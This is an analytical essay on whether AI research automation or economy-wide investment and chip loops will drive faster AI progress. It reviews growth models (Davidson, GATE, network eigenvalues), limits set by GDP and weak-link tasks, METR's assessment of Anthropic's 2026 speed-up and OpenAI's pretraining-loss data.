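In the long run, AI companies can't spend more than the economy produces. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman puts US spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. If that spending doubled every year while nominal GDP grew by 5 percent a year, it would exceed GDP in less than six years. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase "run out of GDP" for the risk that productivity grows too slowly to keep paying for AI.

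The slowdown would come long before that. Two more doublings would bring AI spending to almost 10 percent of GDP, which is a lot, given that all private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres comes to 16.1 percent. If investors and companies stopped at 10 percent, AI spending could grow only as fast as the economy, about 2 percent a year after inflation. If a dollar still bought 1.35 times as much computing power each year, new capacity would grow about 1.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and would double every 26 months instead of every nine. Customers and investors outside the United States could delay this, but only by two more doublings, because the US accounts for about a quarter of world output.

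Forecasters expect spending growth to slow. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. One more doubling would take annual spending above that average. Capital Economics expects the largest companies to spend about $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, a rise of only 25 percent. Local opposition could slow growth further. Developers cancelled at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

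The limit would ease if AI raised output fast enough. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the building boom had added about 0.3 percent to US GDP by the third quarter of 2026. By then, spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but companies import about three-quarters of what they buy, and imports don't count towards US output. The rise in share prices encouraged people to spend more, which brought the total effect to about 0.6 percent.

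Furman calls this the result of one model and not the definitive truth. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that imports greatly reduce the boom's contribution to growth. Official statistics may understate that contribution, since another Epoch AI report estimates that they miss most of the income Nvidia earns in the US. Counting it would add about 0.3 percentage points to growth. These gains come from building data centres and would disappear if the building stopped. To keep paying for itself, the investment loop needs gains from using AI. Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large", and Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in US productivity probably has older causes.

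### Progress that stays inside the laboratory

Faster AI progress doesn't have to raise output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad capabilities, which help produce goods and services. Only narrow capabilities are part of the laboratory loop.

Broad capabilities might even improve more slowly while algorithms accelerate. Suppose the laboratory loop has a total strength of 1.2, so each 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2 percent. Suppose also that the elasticity of broad capabilities with respect to efficiency falls by 0.3 percent with each 1 percent gain in efficiency, perhaps because good data on the outside world are running short. Once efficiency has improved tenfold, it grows about 1.6 times as fast as at the start. But each 1 percent gain then adds only half as much to broad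 capabilities, so they improve about 20 percent more slowly than at the start.

Cunningham and colleagues call the clean division between narrow and broad acceleration a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to mathematics and programming, so it would still affect some industries. It could also spread further. For example, an AI system working only to raise its scores on research benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use, which would help with almost any job. They still think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, and the evidence on AI's uneven abilities supports this view.

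### The economy's weakest tasks

Even if AI becomes more broadly capable, output might rise only slowly. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks economic growth may well accelerate, but he argues that "weak links" will delay the gains. People now have access to about 100 million times as many transistors on a desktop computer as they did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix, a standard calculation on a table of numbers, almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

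By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share s of all tasks in the economy at no cost and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks, output becomes 1/(1 − s) times as large. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so even unlimited free software would raise US output by only about 2 percent.

| Share of tasks AI does for free | Output compared with before | Extra growth per year if the change takes 20 years |
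|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 0.1% |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% |

Automating the first half of all tasks doubles output, while going from 90 to 99 percent automation multiplies it by ten. This is why Jones says growth can't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. As in the laboratory, the limit is looser if the mix of tasks can change.

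Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a fuller model and fit it to US history. They find that within individual tasks, machine productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. It accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists.

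Their forecasts depend heavily on the speed of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites results in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might come some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, where every task improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by then, because he or she thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Todd says most arguments against explosive growth are really arguments that AI able to replace workers won't exist.

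Todd has a point. Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that full automation would make growth far faster, but they disagree about when the last tasks will be automated. The steady growth that Clancy pointed to supports Jones's view, but it is weak evidence of how long those tasks will take to automate with machines that can learn new ones.

### Whether research or ordinary work matters more

A weak-link economy seems to favour the laboratory loop, because AI research could speed up while ordinary work lags. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues instead that AI's main economic effect will come from doing ordinary jobs across the economy. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises their evidence that research and development (R&D) has historically contributed only about 20 percent of labour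 productivity growth. Investment and the spread of existing methods accounted for much of the rest.

Second, Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI will automate research before most other jobs. They think research is harder to automate than it seems, because much of the work depends on skills other than reasoning, such as taking initiative, working with images and physical objects, and keeping track of a long project. An AI system that could do all of this could do most other jobs too, and those jobs are worth far more in total than research. Their claim is that formal research is a small part of what produces technological progress, not that such progress matters little.

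The 20 percent figure is a good reason not to assume that more research automatically means more growth. But it comes from an economy in which human researchers were scarce, so it doesn't measure what a hundred times as many would add. The argument about order also depends on AI having to do a researcher's whole job. Partial automation can strengthen the laboratory loop, and it has already gone much further at Anthropic than in most US businesses.

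Erdil and Barnett may still be right that most of the eventual gains will come from AI doing ordinary work, even if they are wrong about what accelerates first. AI research could accelerate before the wider economy while contributing little to output directly.

The investment loop depends on which abilities customers will pay for. One of the most profitable so far is programming, which is also one of the narrow capabilities. Anthropic's growth from mid-2025 to mid-2026 came largely from its coding agent. The market for programming is large but limited. Two percent of US GDP is about $670 billion a year, and worldwide AI revenue was already running at about half that in October 2026. AI companies can also win work that businesses now pay their own programmers to do, so the market is larger than software sales alone. But to reach the $2 trillion that Capital Economics mentions, they would probably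 also have to sell a great deal of other work, which would require the broad capabilities that a laboratory can do without.

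## Models that contain both the laboratory loop and the economy-wide loops

Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate can accelerate together. Better software helps engineers design better chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and the revenue pays for more of both. Separate estimates for the laboratory and the economy therefore can't settle which will accelerate faster. That takes a model with four features:

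- **Both kinds of loop.** The model needs the laboratory loop and at least one economy-wide loop.
- **Links between the loops.** Laboratory discoveries have to be able to speed up the economy, and the economy's money and chips have to reach the laboratory.
- **Delays.** Each loop needs its own waiting times.
- **Bottlenecks.** These include tasks that resist automation, scarce chips and ceilings on technology.

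None of the main candidates has all four.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built an early model of this kind in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020, and counted it only if organisations could profitably hand it over to AI within a year and there were enough chips to replace everyone doing it.

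Davidson treated this as a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first. His best guess was 10,000 times, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

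In his simulation, more capable AI takes over more of the work in software research, chip research and the rest of the economy. Software and chips then improve faster and output rises, which pays for larger training runs. The model therefore contains the laboratory loop, the investment loop and a loop through chip research.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Rough estimate, with human investment only | 8 |
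| Full model, with human investment only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI doing more of the work | 5 |
| Median of many runs with uncertain inputs | 3 |

The full model gives a longer time than the rough estimate because it includes more bottlenecks. The second and third rows show how much feedback from AI matters. Davidson switched off AI's contribution to all kinds of work at once, so the seven years saved can't be divided among the laboratory, the chip industry and everything else.

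He also assumed that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than other work, so the laboratory's lead is partly built into the model. In the median run, the share of cognitive work that AI can do rises from 20 to 100 percent in 2.9 years in the general economy and in 4.3 years in research on software and chips. The rise is faster in the general economy because it starts later. By the time AI can do a fifth of ordinary cognitive work, it may already do most of AI research, which speeds up further progress.

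The longer *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes how fast AI's abilities grow from how fast AI changes the world. Regulation could delay the use of capable AI for decades. Or adoption delays could shrink as AI improves, so that the economy changes faster than AI's abilities do. In the report's model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay fixed.

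Davidson measured economic impact by comparing how long successive doublings of world output take. In data from Roodman, the doubling that ended in 1870 took 83 years and the next took 33, so the second was 2.5 times as fast. None of the five doublings since 1913 was even twice as fast as the one before. Davidson expected a couple of future doublings to be three or four times as fast as the one before, and the ones after that to be slightly less than twice as fast.

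The model leaves out the time between developing an AI system and deploying it. Davidson used his own judgment to adjust for this and other gaps. His median stayed at three years, but the duration he gave a 10 percent chance of being exceeded rose from 12.5 years to 20. Adjusting the estimate is an honest way to treat a missing delay, but it can't show which loop the delay would slow more.

### GATE, an economy without a laboratory loop

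*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) models the world economy around the same idea of effective compute. Money buys chips and pays for research on chips and software. The compute trains AI systems that can do more kinds of tasks, and also runs copies of them. The copies and human workers produce output, part of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner makes all the spending decisions to maximize the value of consumption over time.

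GATE models software progress with the Jones equation but measures research effort in dollars instead of number of researchers. This keeps the model simple, and the GATE paper argues that money becomes a better measure of research effort as AI does more of the work.

GATE also lacks the laboratory loop. If the budget stays the same and ideas get harder to find, software progress in GATE slows, even after AI has automated every task in the economy. In a real laboratory, the same budget would run more AI researchers as software improved. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, say that a software intelligence explosion is not possible in GATE in the usual sense. Software could improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew at about 1,000 percent a year.

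The investment loop is powerful by comparison. In its announcement of the model, Epoch AI reported simulated growth of 2 to 20 times the historical average of about 3 percent a year during automation. Potlogea and Ho were surprised to find that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks.

This is partly because of how GATE combines tasks. Its default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, so tasks are complements, but output can still grow when one is in short supply. If AI did 30 percent of tasks at no cost and all workers moved to the other 70 percent, the combined labour input would rise about 2.5-fold, or 20 percent a year if spread over five years. Under Amdahl's law, it would rise only 1.4-fold. The result therefore depends on an elasticity about which economists have little evidence.

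Some of the outputs are wrong as forecasts. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. US spending on data centres and their equipment had reached only about a thirtieth of that by late 2026. The default settings also produce world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called far too aggressive to be plausible.

Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions that slow growth: companies invest less because competitors copy their research, investors doubt how far automation can go, and workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks. With all three, the model's economy still grows 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. They count this as evidence that rapid growth is a robust result. It does hold under these three changes, but the gap between the planner's spending and real spending remains large, and they can't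 say which of several explanations accounts for it.

GATE also leaves out technological progress outside AI, because including it would make growth infinite for many settings, and the planner's calculation can't handle unlimited future consumption. If AI speeds up progress in medicine or materials science, output in the model therefore doesn't change. This omission probably makes the model's growth too slow after full automation.

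### When weak loops accelerate together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest and most general of these models, which describes the economy as a network of research sectors. Research in each sector has diminishing returns, but progress and automation in one sector can make research in others more productive. Higher output also funds more research.

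Cunningham and colleagues show how to write such a network as a matrix, a table with one row and one column for each technology. Each entry is the percentage by which the gains in the row's technology rise when the column's technology improves by 1 percent. Take a made-up economy with only software and chips:

| | Software improves by 1% | Chips improve by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in software rise by | 0.8% | 0.3% |
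| Gains in chips rise by | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The 0.8 and 0.7 are the sectors' effects on themselves, and each plays the role of p in the growth equation. Because both are below 1, each technology on its own would improve at a falling percentage rate.

If software and chips both improve by 1 percent, the gains in software rise by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 percent and the gains in chips rise by 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 percent. Gains rise by more than levels in both sectors, so both growth rates increase. The economy accelerates, although neither sector could accelerate alone.

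The number 1.1 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies some mix of changes without altering the mix, and here the mix is an equal improvement in both. For two sectors it comes from a formula:

largest eigenvalue = ½ × (0.8 + 0.7 + √((0.8 − 0.7)² + 4 × 0.3 × 0.4)) = ½ × (1.5 + 0.7) = 1.10

With any number of sectors, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. With one sector, this condition reduces to p > 1.

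When two sectors would each fade alone, a shortcut gives the same answer. Growth accelerates if the product of the cross effects is larger than the product of the amounts by which the sectors fall short of 1. Software falls short by 0.2 and chips by 0.3, which multiply to 0.06. The cross effects multiply to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so growth accelerates. It would still accelerate if both cross effects were a quarter smaller, but not if they were a third smaller.

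The shortcut also shows that a modest link can matter when software's own effect is close to 1. With the same 0.7 and 0.4 in the other row, if software's own effect were 0.95, a shortfall of only 0.05, a cross effect of 0.05 from chips to software would be enough. If software's own effect were 0.5, the cross effect would have to exceed 0.375.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran what they call a simple simulation, with numbers chosen to match trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks in the other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years.

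A rough calculation shows how sensitive such dates are. Suppose that every technology in the network initially triples each year, as algorithmic efficiency recently has, and that improvements reinforce one another equally. The growth rate then rises in proportion to the technology's level raised to the power of the eigenvalue minus 1. The time to the singularity in years is 1 / ((eigenvalue − 1) × 1.1), where 1.1 is the continuous annual growth rate of something that triples each year.

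| Largest eigenvalue | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|
| 1.02 | 46 |
| 1.05 | 18 |
| 1.10 | 9 |
| 1.15 | 6 |
| 1.30 | 3 |

An eigenvalue of about 1.15 would give a date six years away in this simplified case. Existing estimates of returns to research can't distinguish 1.15 from 1.02 or from 0.9. The six-year figure therefore shows what full automation of software research could do, but it is little evidence of when it would happen.

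According to the abstract, the result also holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. To estimate how fast that might have to be using Amdahl's law, suppose AI starts by doing 90 percent of research tasks at 10 times human speed, and its speed then doubles repeatedly.

| AI's speed compared with people | Research speed if AI's share stays at 90% | Research speed if people's share halves each time |
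|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 20 times | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| 40 times | 8.2 | 20.3 |
| 80 times | 9.0 | 40.3 |

In the last column, people do 10 percent of the tasks, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. Research keeps doubling in speed only because the human share shrinks as quickly as AI gets faster. That is hard to keep up if the last tasks are the hardest. Shrinking the human share also doesn't relieve a shortage of chips for experiments.

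### Three channels and what they add up to

Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue test to five quantities that can accumulate: algorithmic efficiency, training data, training compute, experiment compute, and compute for running AI researchers. The test simplifies to whether the sum of three strengths exceeds 1.

- **The core loop.** As before, its strength is returns to research times pass-through.
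- **Money for training.** This is the part of the investment loop that buys training compute and data, and it doesn't need better algorithms at all. Its strength is the elasticity of output to capability, times the sum of capability's elasticities to training compute and to data.
- **Money for research compute.** Better algorithms make AI more capable, which raises output. The output buys chips for experiments and for AI researchers, which lead to better algorithms. This strength multiplies the elasticities of capability to efficiency and of output to capability by returns to research, and then by compute's weight in research effort.

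The condition assumes that spending on compute and data rises by 1 percent when output does, and that neither past ideas nor the training channel is strong enough to accelerate growth on its own. If more capable AI didn't raise output, the second and third channels would vanish, leaving only the laboratory's own condition.

Cunningham and colleagues didn't calculate the full sum, but figures already given allow a rough estimate. The table uses a value of 1 for returns to research, counts compute as two-thirds of research effort, and leaves out data. The first two rows measure output by the growth in AI industry revenue in the year to October 2026.

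| Output, and strength of the core loop | Core loop | Money for training | Money for research compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue, with the most favourable core loop | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| AI revenue, with labour as a third of research effort | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Firms' output, as executives expect it to grow | 0.56 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.56 |

The second row is the most consistent because its labour and compute weights add up to one. It puts the AI industry near the threshold, with most of the strength coming from money.

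The first two totals are probably too high, because they use the same generous reading of revenue as the earlier estimate and assume that chip sales grow as fast as revenue. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year while revenue grew 4.2-fold, the two money channels would be about a third weaker, and the totals would fall to roughly 1.1 and 0.7. So even on generous figures, it is unclear whether the AI industry as a whole had passed the threshold.

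### Why the eigenvalue doesn't say which loop leads

An eigenvalue sums up a whole network in one number, so different networks can have the same eigenvalue even if they run at very different speeds.

The two-sector economy had an eigenvalue of 1.10 because software and chips helped each other. The eigenvalue is also 1.10 in a network where software's own effect is 1.1, chips' own effect is 0.5 and neither helps the other. In that network the laboratory accelerates alone and progress in chip technology fades, so the same eigenvalue can occur whether or not the laboratory pulls ahead.

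The eigenvalue also describes where growth ends up, but growth can look quite different on the way there. In the table, the two-sector economy starts with software efficiency tripling each year and computing power per dollar rising by 35 percent a year, roughly the recent rates. The table shows how many times better each technology would become in a year if it kept improving at the pace it had reached at each point.

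| Years from the start | Software | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 16 | 16 |

Software progress slows for almost three years and needs more than six to get back to its starting pace, because its feedback on itself is below 1 and chip technology at first improves too slowly to make up the difference. Chip progress accelerates from the first day because of the advances in software. Anyone who measured only the laboratory in year 3 would conclude that the loop was fading, but the curves go to infinity after about 15.6 years.

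In this economy, software improves faster than chips for the first several years, but chips accelerate first. The matrix entries are invented, so this is not a forecast. It does show that an eigenvalue above 1 is compatible with either technology accelerating first.

The matrix and its eigenvalue also leave out the time scale. If the constants in every equation were ten times larger, everything in the table would happen in a tenth of the time, but the matrix and eigenvalue would stay the same. Much of the difference between a software team and a chip factory is in those constants.

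### Delays in the four models

The next table compares the models on the features that a decisive one would need.

| Model | Laboratory loop | Economy-wide loops | Delays | Bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Yes | Investment and chip research | None in the simulation; adjusted by eye | Tasks AI can't do, physical capital |
| GATE | No | Investment | No fixed waits; fast expansion costs more | Tasks AI can't do, heat, ceilings on technology |
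| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Yes | Other research sectors, and output that pays for research | None in the eigenvalue condition | Tasks AI can't do |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Yes | Output that pays for compute and data | None | Elasticities that fall over time |

GATE comes nearest to including a delay. In its equations, the cost of adding computing capacity rises more than proportionally with the speed of expansion. For example, if the relevant exponent is 3 and the scale constant is 1, doubling the stock of chips within a year costs 2.3 times as much per chip as expanding very gradually, and tripling it costs 4.3 times as much.

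GATE represents limits on expansion as rising costs rather than delays, so its planner can always expand faster by paying more. But a chip factory takes roughly 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, according to figures cited in the *GATE* paper, and money cannot remove that wait. GATE also feeds compute into the largest training run continuously, so the model has no rounds. *GATE* justifies this on the grounds that training budgets grow so quickly that the latest addition makes up most of the total. That works for forecasting the size of training runs, but it leaves out the months between starting a run and being able to use the result.

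Leaving out delays makes the investment loop look too fast compared with the laboratory loop, because investment has longer delays. It also speeds up the laboratory loop, since its rounds can then shrink to nothing. Ord's result on rounds with a minimum length would rule out all the singularities in these models, including the six-year one.

### The comparison that would decide it

The missing model would track software efficiency, chip technology, the stock of chips, AI's abilities and economic output. It would measure AI's ability to do AI research separately from its ability to do ordinary work, without assuming whether the laboratory pulls ahead of the economy. Each link would have its own delay, perhaps three months for a round of software improvements, two years for a chip factory and several years for firms to reorganise around AI. Research effort would combine people, AI researchers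 and experiments, and users could change how easily one substitutes for another.

Its main use would be a comparison of four runs from the same starting point.

| Run | What stays fixed |
|---|---|
| 1. Both loops on | Nothing |
| 2. Laboratory loop off | AI's contribution to AI research stays at today's level |
| 3. Economy-wide loops off | The stock of chips and research budgets stay at today's level |
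| 4. Both off | Both of the above |

In run 2, companies would still sell AI, buy chips and train larger models, but better AI would no longer lead to more research. If software progress accelerated almost as much as in run 1, the acceleration would come mainly from chips and money. If the acceleration disappeared in run 2 but remained in run 3, it would come from the laboratory loop.

Most likely, growth accelerates only when both loops operate. Suppose that, of software's own effect of 0.8 in the earlier example, 0.5 comes from past ideas and 0.3 from AI doing research. Switching off the laboratory loop lowers the eigenvalue from 1.10 to 0.96. Leaving that loop on but cutting the links between software and chips lowers it to 0.8. Both values are below 1, so growth stops accelerating in either case.

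That is why the runs should report dates and growth rates as well as whether growth accelerates. Comparing the date when the growth rate of AI's abilities doubles with the date when that of world output doubles would answer the question most directly. The modeller would then repeat all four runs with longer and shorter waits. The order of the two dates might change if chips reached laboratories a year sooner or training took twice as long, and such a change would be a reason to measure the waits before trusting any forecast. Fitting the model would also need figures that AI companies mostly keep private.

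## Whether AI progress sped up in 2026, and what further data would show

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and METR published what it could on 5 November 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI published a record of how well its base models (models before any later training) predict code. Both companies usually keep such figures private. Both improved their models faster in 2026 than before, but METR and OpenAI attribute this to different causes.

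### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic invited METR to do the work, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic was about to list its shares, and a finding of rapid progress could attract investors but could equally alarm regulators.

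The staff held about 15 interviews. They also saw scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, and Anthropic's spending on its own agents. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Measure | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
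|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The first row means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in about two. METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

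METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case its speed-up is smaller than it looks. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its scores the better guide to progress.

Whether AI progress appears to have sped up in 2026 depends a good deal on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. The newest internal models make that argument hard to sustain. But including them could exaggerate the change if older models are dated by their release and the newest ones by an earlier, internal date. If the internal date is three months before release,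 a 12-month comparison would contain 15 months of progress, and the pace would appear 1.25 times as fast.

METR lists other reasons its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks with checkable answers, and AI may improve fastest on those tasks. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But some growth rates rose again shortly before the assessment ended, and the index has at times understated how much more useful the models became.

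METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and depend on growing compute, and other inputs would have to grow remarkably to outweigh both. Most of the staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the data. This is some evidence of an acceleration, but outsiders can't see most of what changed their minds.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid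 slowdown calls, research group says*, METR believes the public version understated the acceleration overall.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Several kinds of evidence went into the guess. METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, an obvious alternative explanation. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Staff said AI helped mainly as an assistant, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the 80 percent applies only to the most recent months.

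The surveys are weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called the Slack polls in which employees reported a 12-fold gain very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and an individual's gain is not the same as a company-wide one. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

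METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not public, and said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which the findings did. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Nobody outside the two organisations can check the 80 percent figure, but we can roughly calculate what it requires.

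Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. Scores on the index rise by about the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, so doubling the yearly gain requires effective compute to grow 144-fold a year (12 × 12). If training compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to grow 36-fold. That is 3.3 times the old rate of software progress, because 3^3.3 is about 36.

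The economic researcher Karthik Tadepalli uses a formula from Redwood Research in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

To make software progress 3.3 times as fast without more research compute (the computing power for testing ideas), a company needs 8.6 times as much research labour as it would otherwise have had. If software had been improving tenfold a year, a high estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it needs about 5.7 times as much. Linch (2026) reports in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra puts the speed-up of research work at about tenfold. Her figure is somewhat higher than both requirements.

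*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that R&D compute rose along with labour. When AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also use more compute for experiments. The table applies the formula to the same 3.3-fold speed-up.

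| Research compute, compared with its earlier trend | Research labour needed | Labour's share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| On trend | 8.6 times | 100% |
| Twice the trend | 4.9 times | 74% |
| Four times the trend | 2.8 times | 47% |

If compute rises at the same rate as labour, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up, based on the exponents. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent. Tadepalli also gets less than half.

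Tadepalli's lower share is the better one for judging whether the laboratory loop can run by itself, because that loop works on a fixed stock of chips. Chips that a company buys because AI has made experiments more worthwhile belong to the investment loop. If the question is instead whether AI sped up Anthropic, it is reasonable to argue that AI caused the extra spending too and deserves credit for it.

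Engineers' code output gives a partial check that doesn't depend on opinions. METR (2026) applied a standard formula to the eightfold rise in code per Anthropic engineer. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and the new code is as good as the old, the formula gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times, from coding tools alone. This matches the last row of the table, in which compute explains slightly more than half of the speed-up. But much of the extra code is probably less valuable than the old, and the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

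### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers measure the model's error with the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, and a loss of 0.76 to 2.1.

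In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that pretraining loss is the key to understanding progress in AI, because later training mostly draws out what pretraining put in. He published the loss of OpenAI's models on internal company code that had been kept out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI had been giving its models for over a year.

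*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the 13 models in the record. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line, from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year on the second, which starts in February 2026. The second rate is 7.1 times the first. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

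The factor of seven is large in good part because the loss had fallen so little before. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had a loss little different from GPT-4's, though it came almost three years later. Most of the fall before 2026 therefore happened in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI's models still improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but through larger gains in later training, especially in reasoning. A company that returns to a neglected stage of its work can make fast progress there without speeding up nearly as much overall, so the sevenfold figure for OpenAI and the twofold figure for Anthropic aren't comparable.

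There are also doubts about the measurement:

- OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the change would hide some progress in the slow period.
- The set of test code is small, as OpenAI admits. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement.
- The test code comes from a single company. Better training on similar code would lower the loss even if the model predicted other text no better.
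- Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. If the floor is zero, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 16 percent of the loss that OpenAI could still remove. If the floor is 0.5, it removed 37 percent, a much more impressive gain.

None of these doubts accounts for the whole break, since the largest known change of method came well before 2026. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) also reports two weaknesses of the metric that Pachocki himself lists. A lower loss does not translate directly into ability at particular tasks, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, makes the model more capable without lowering the loss.

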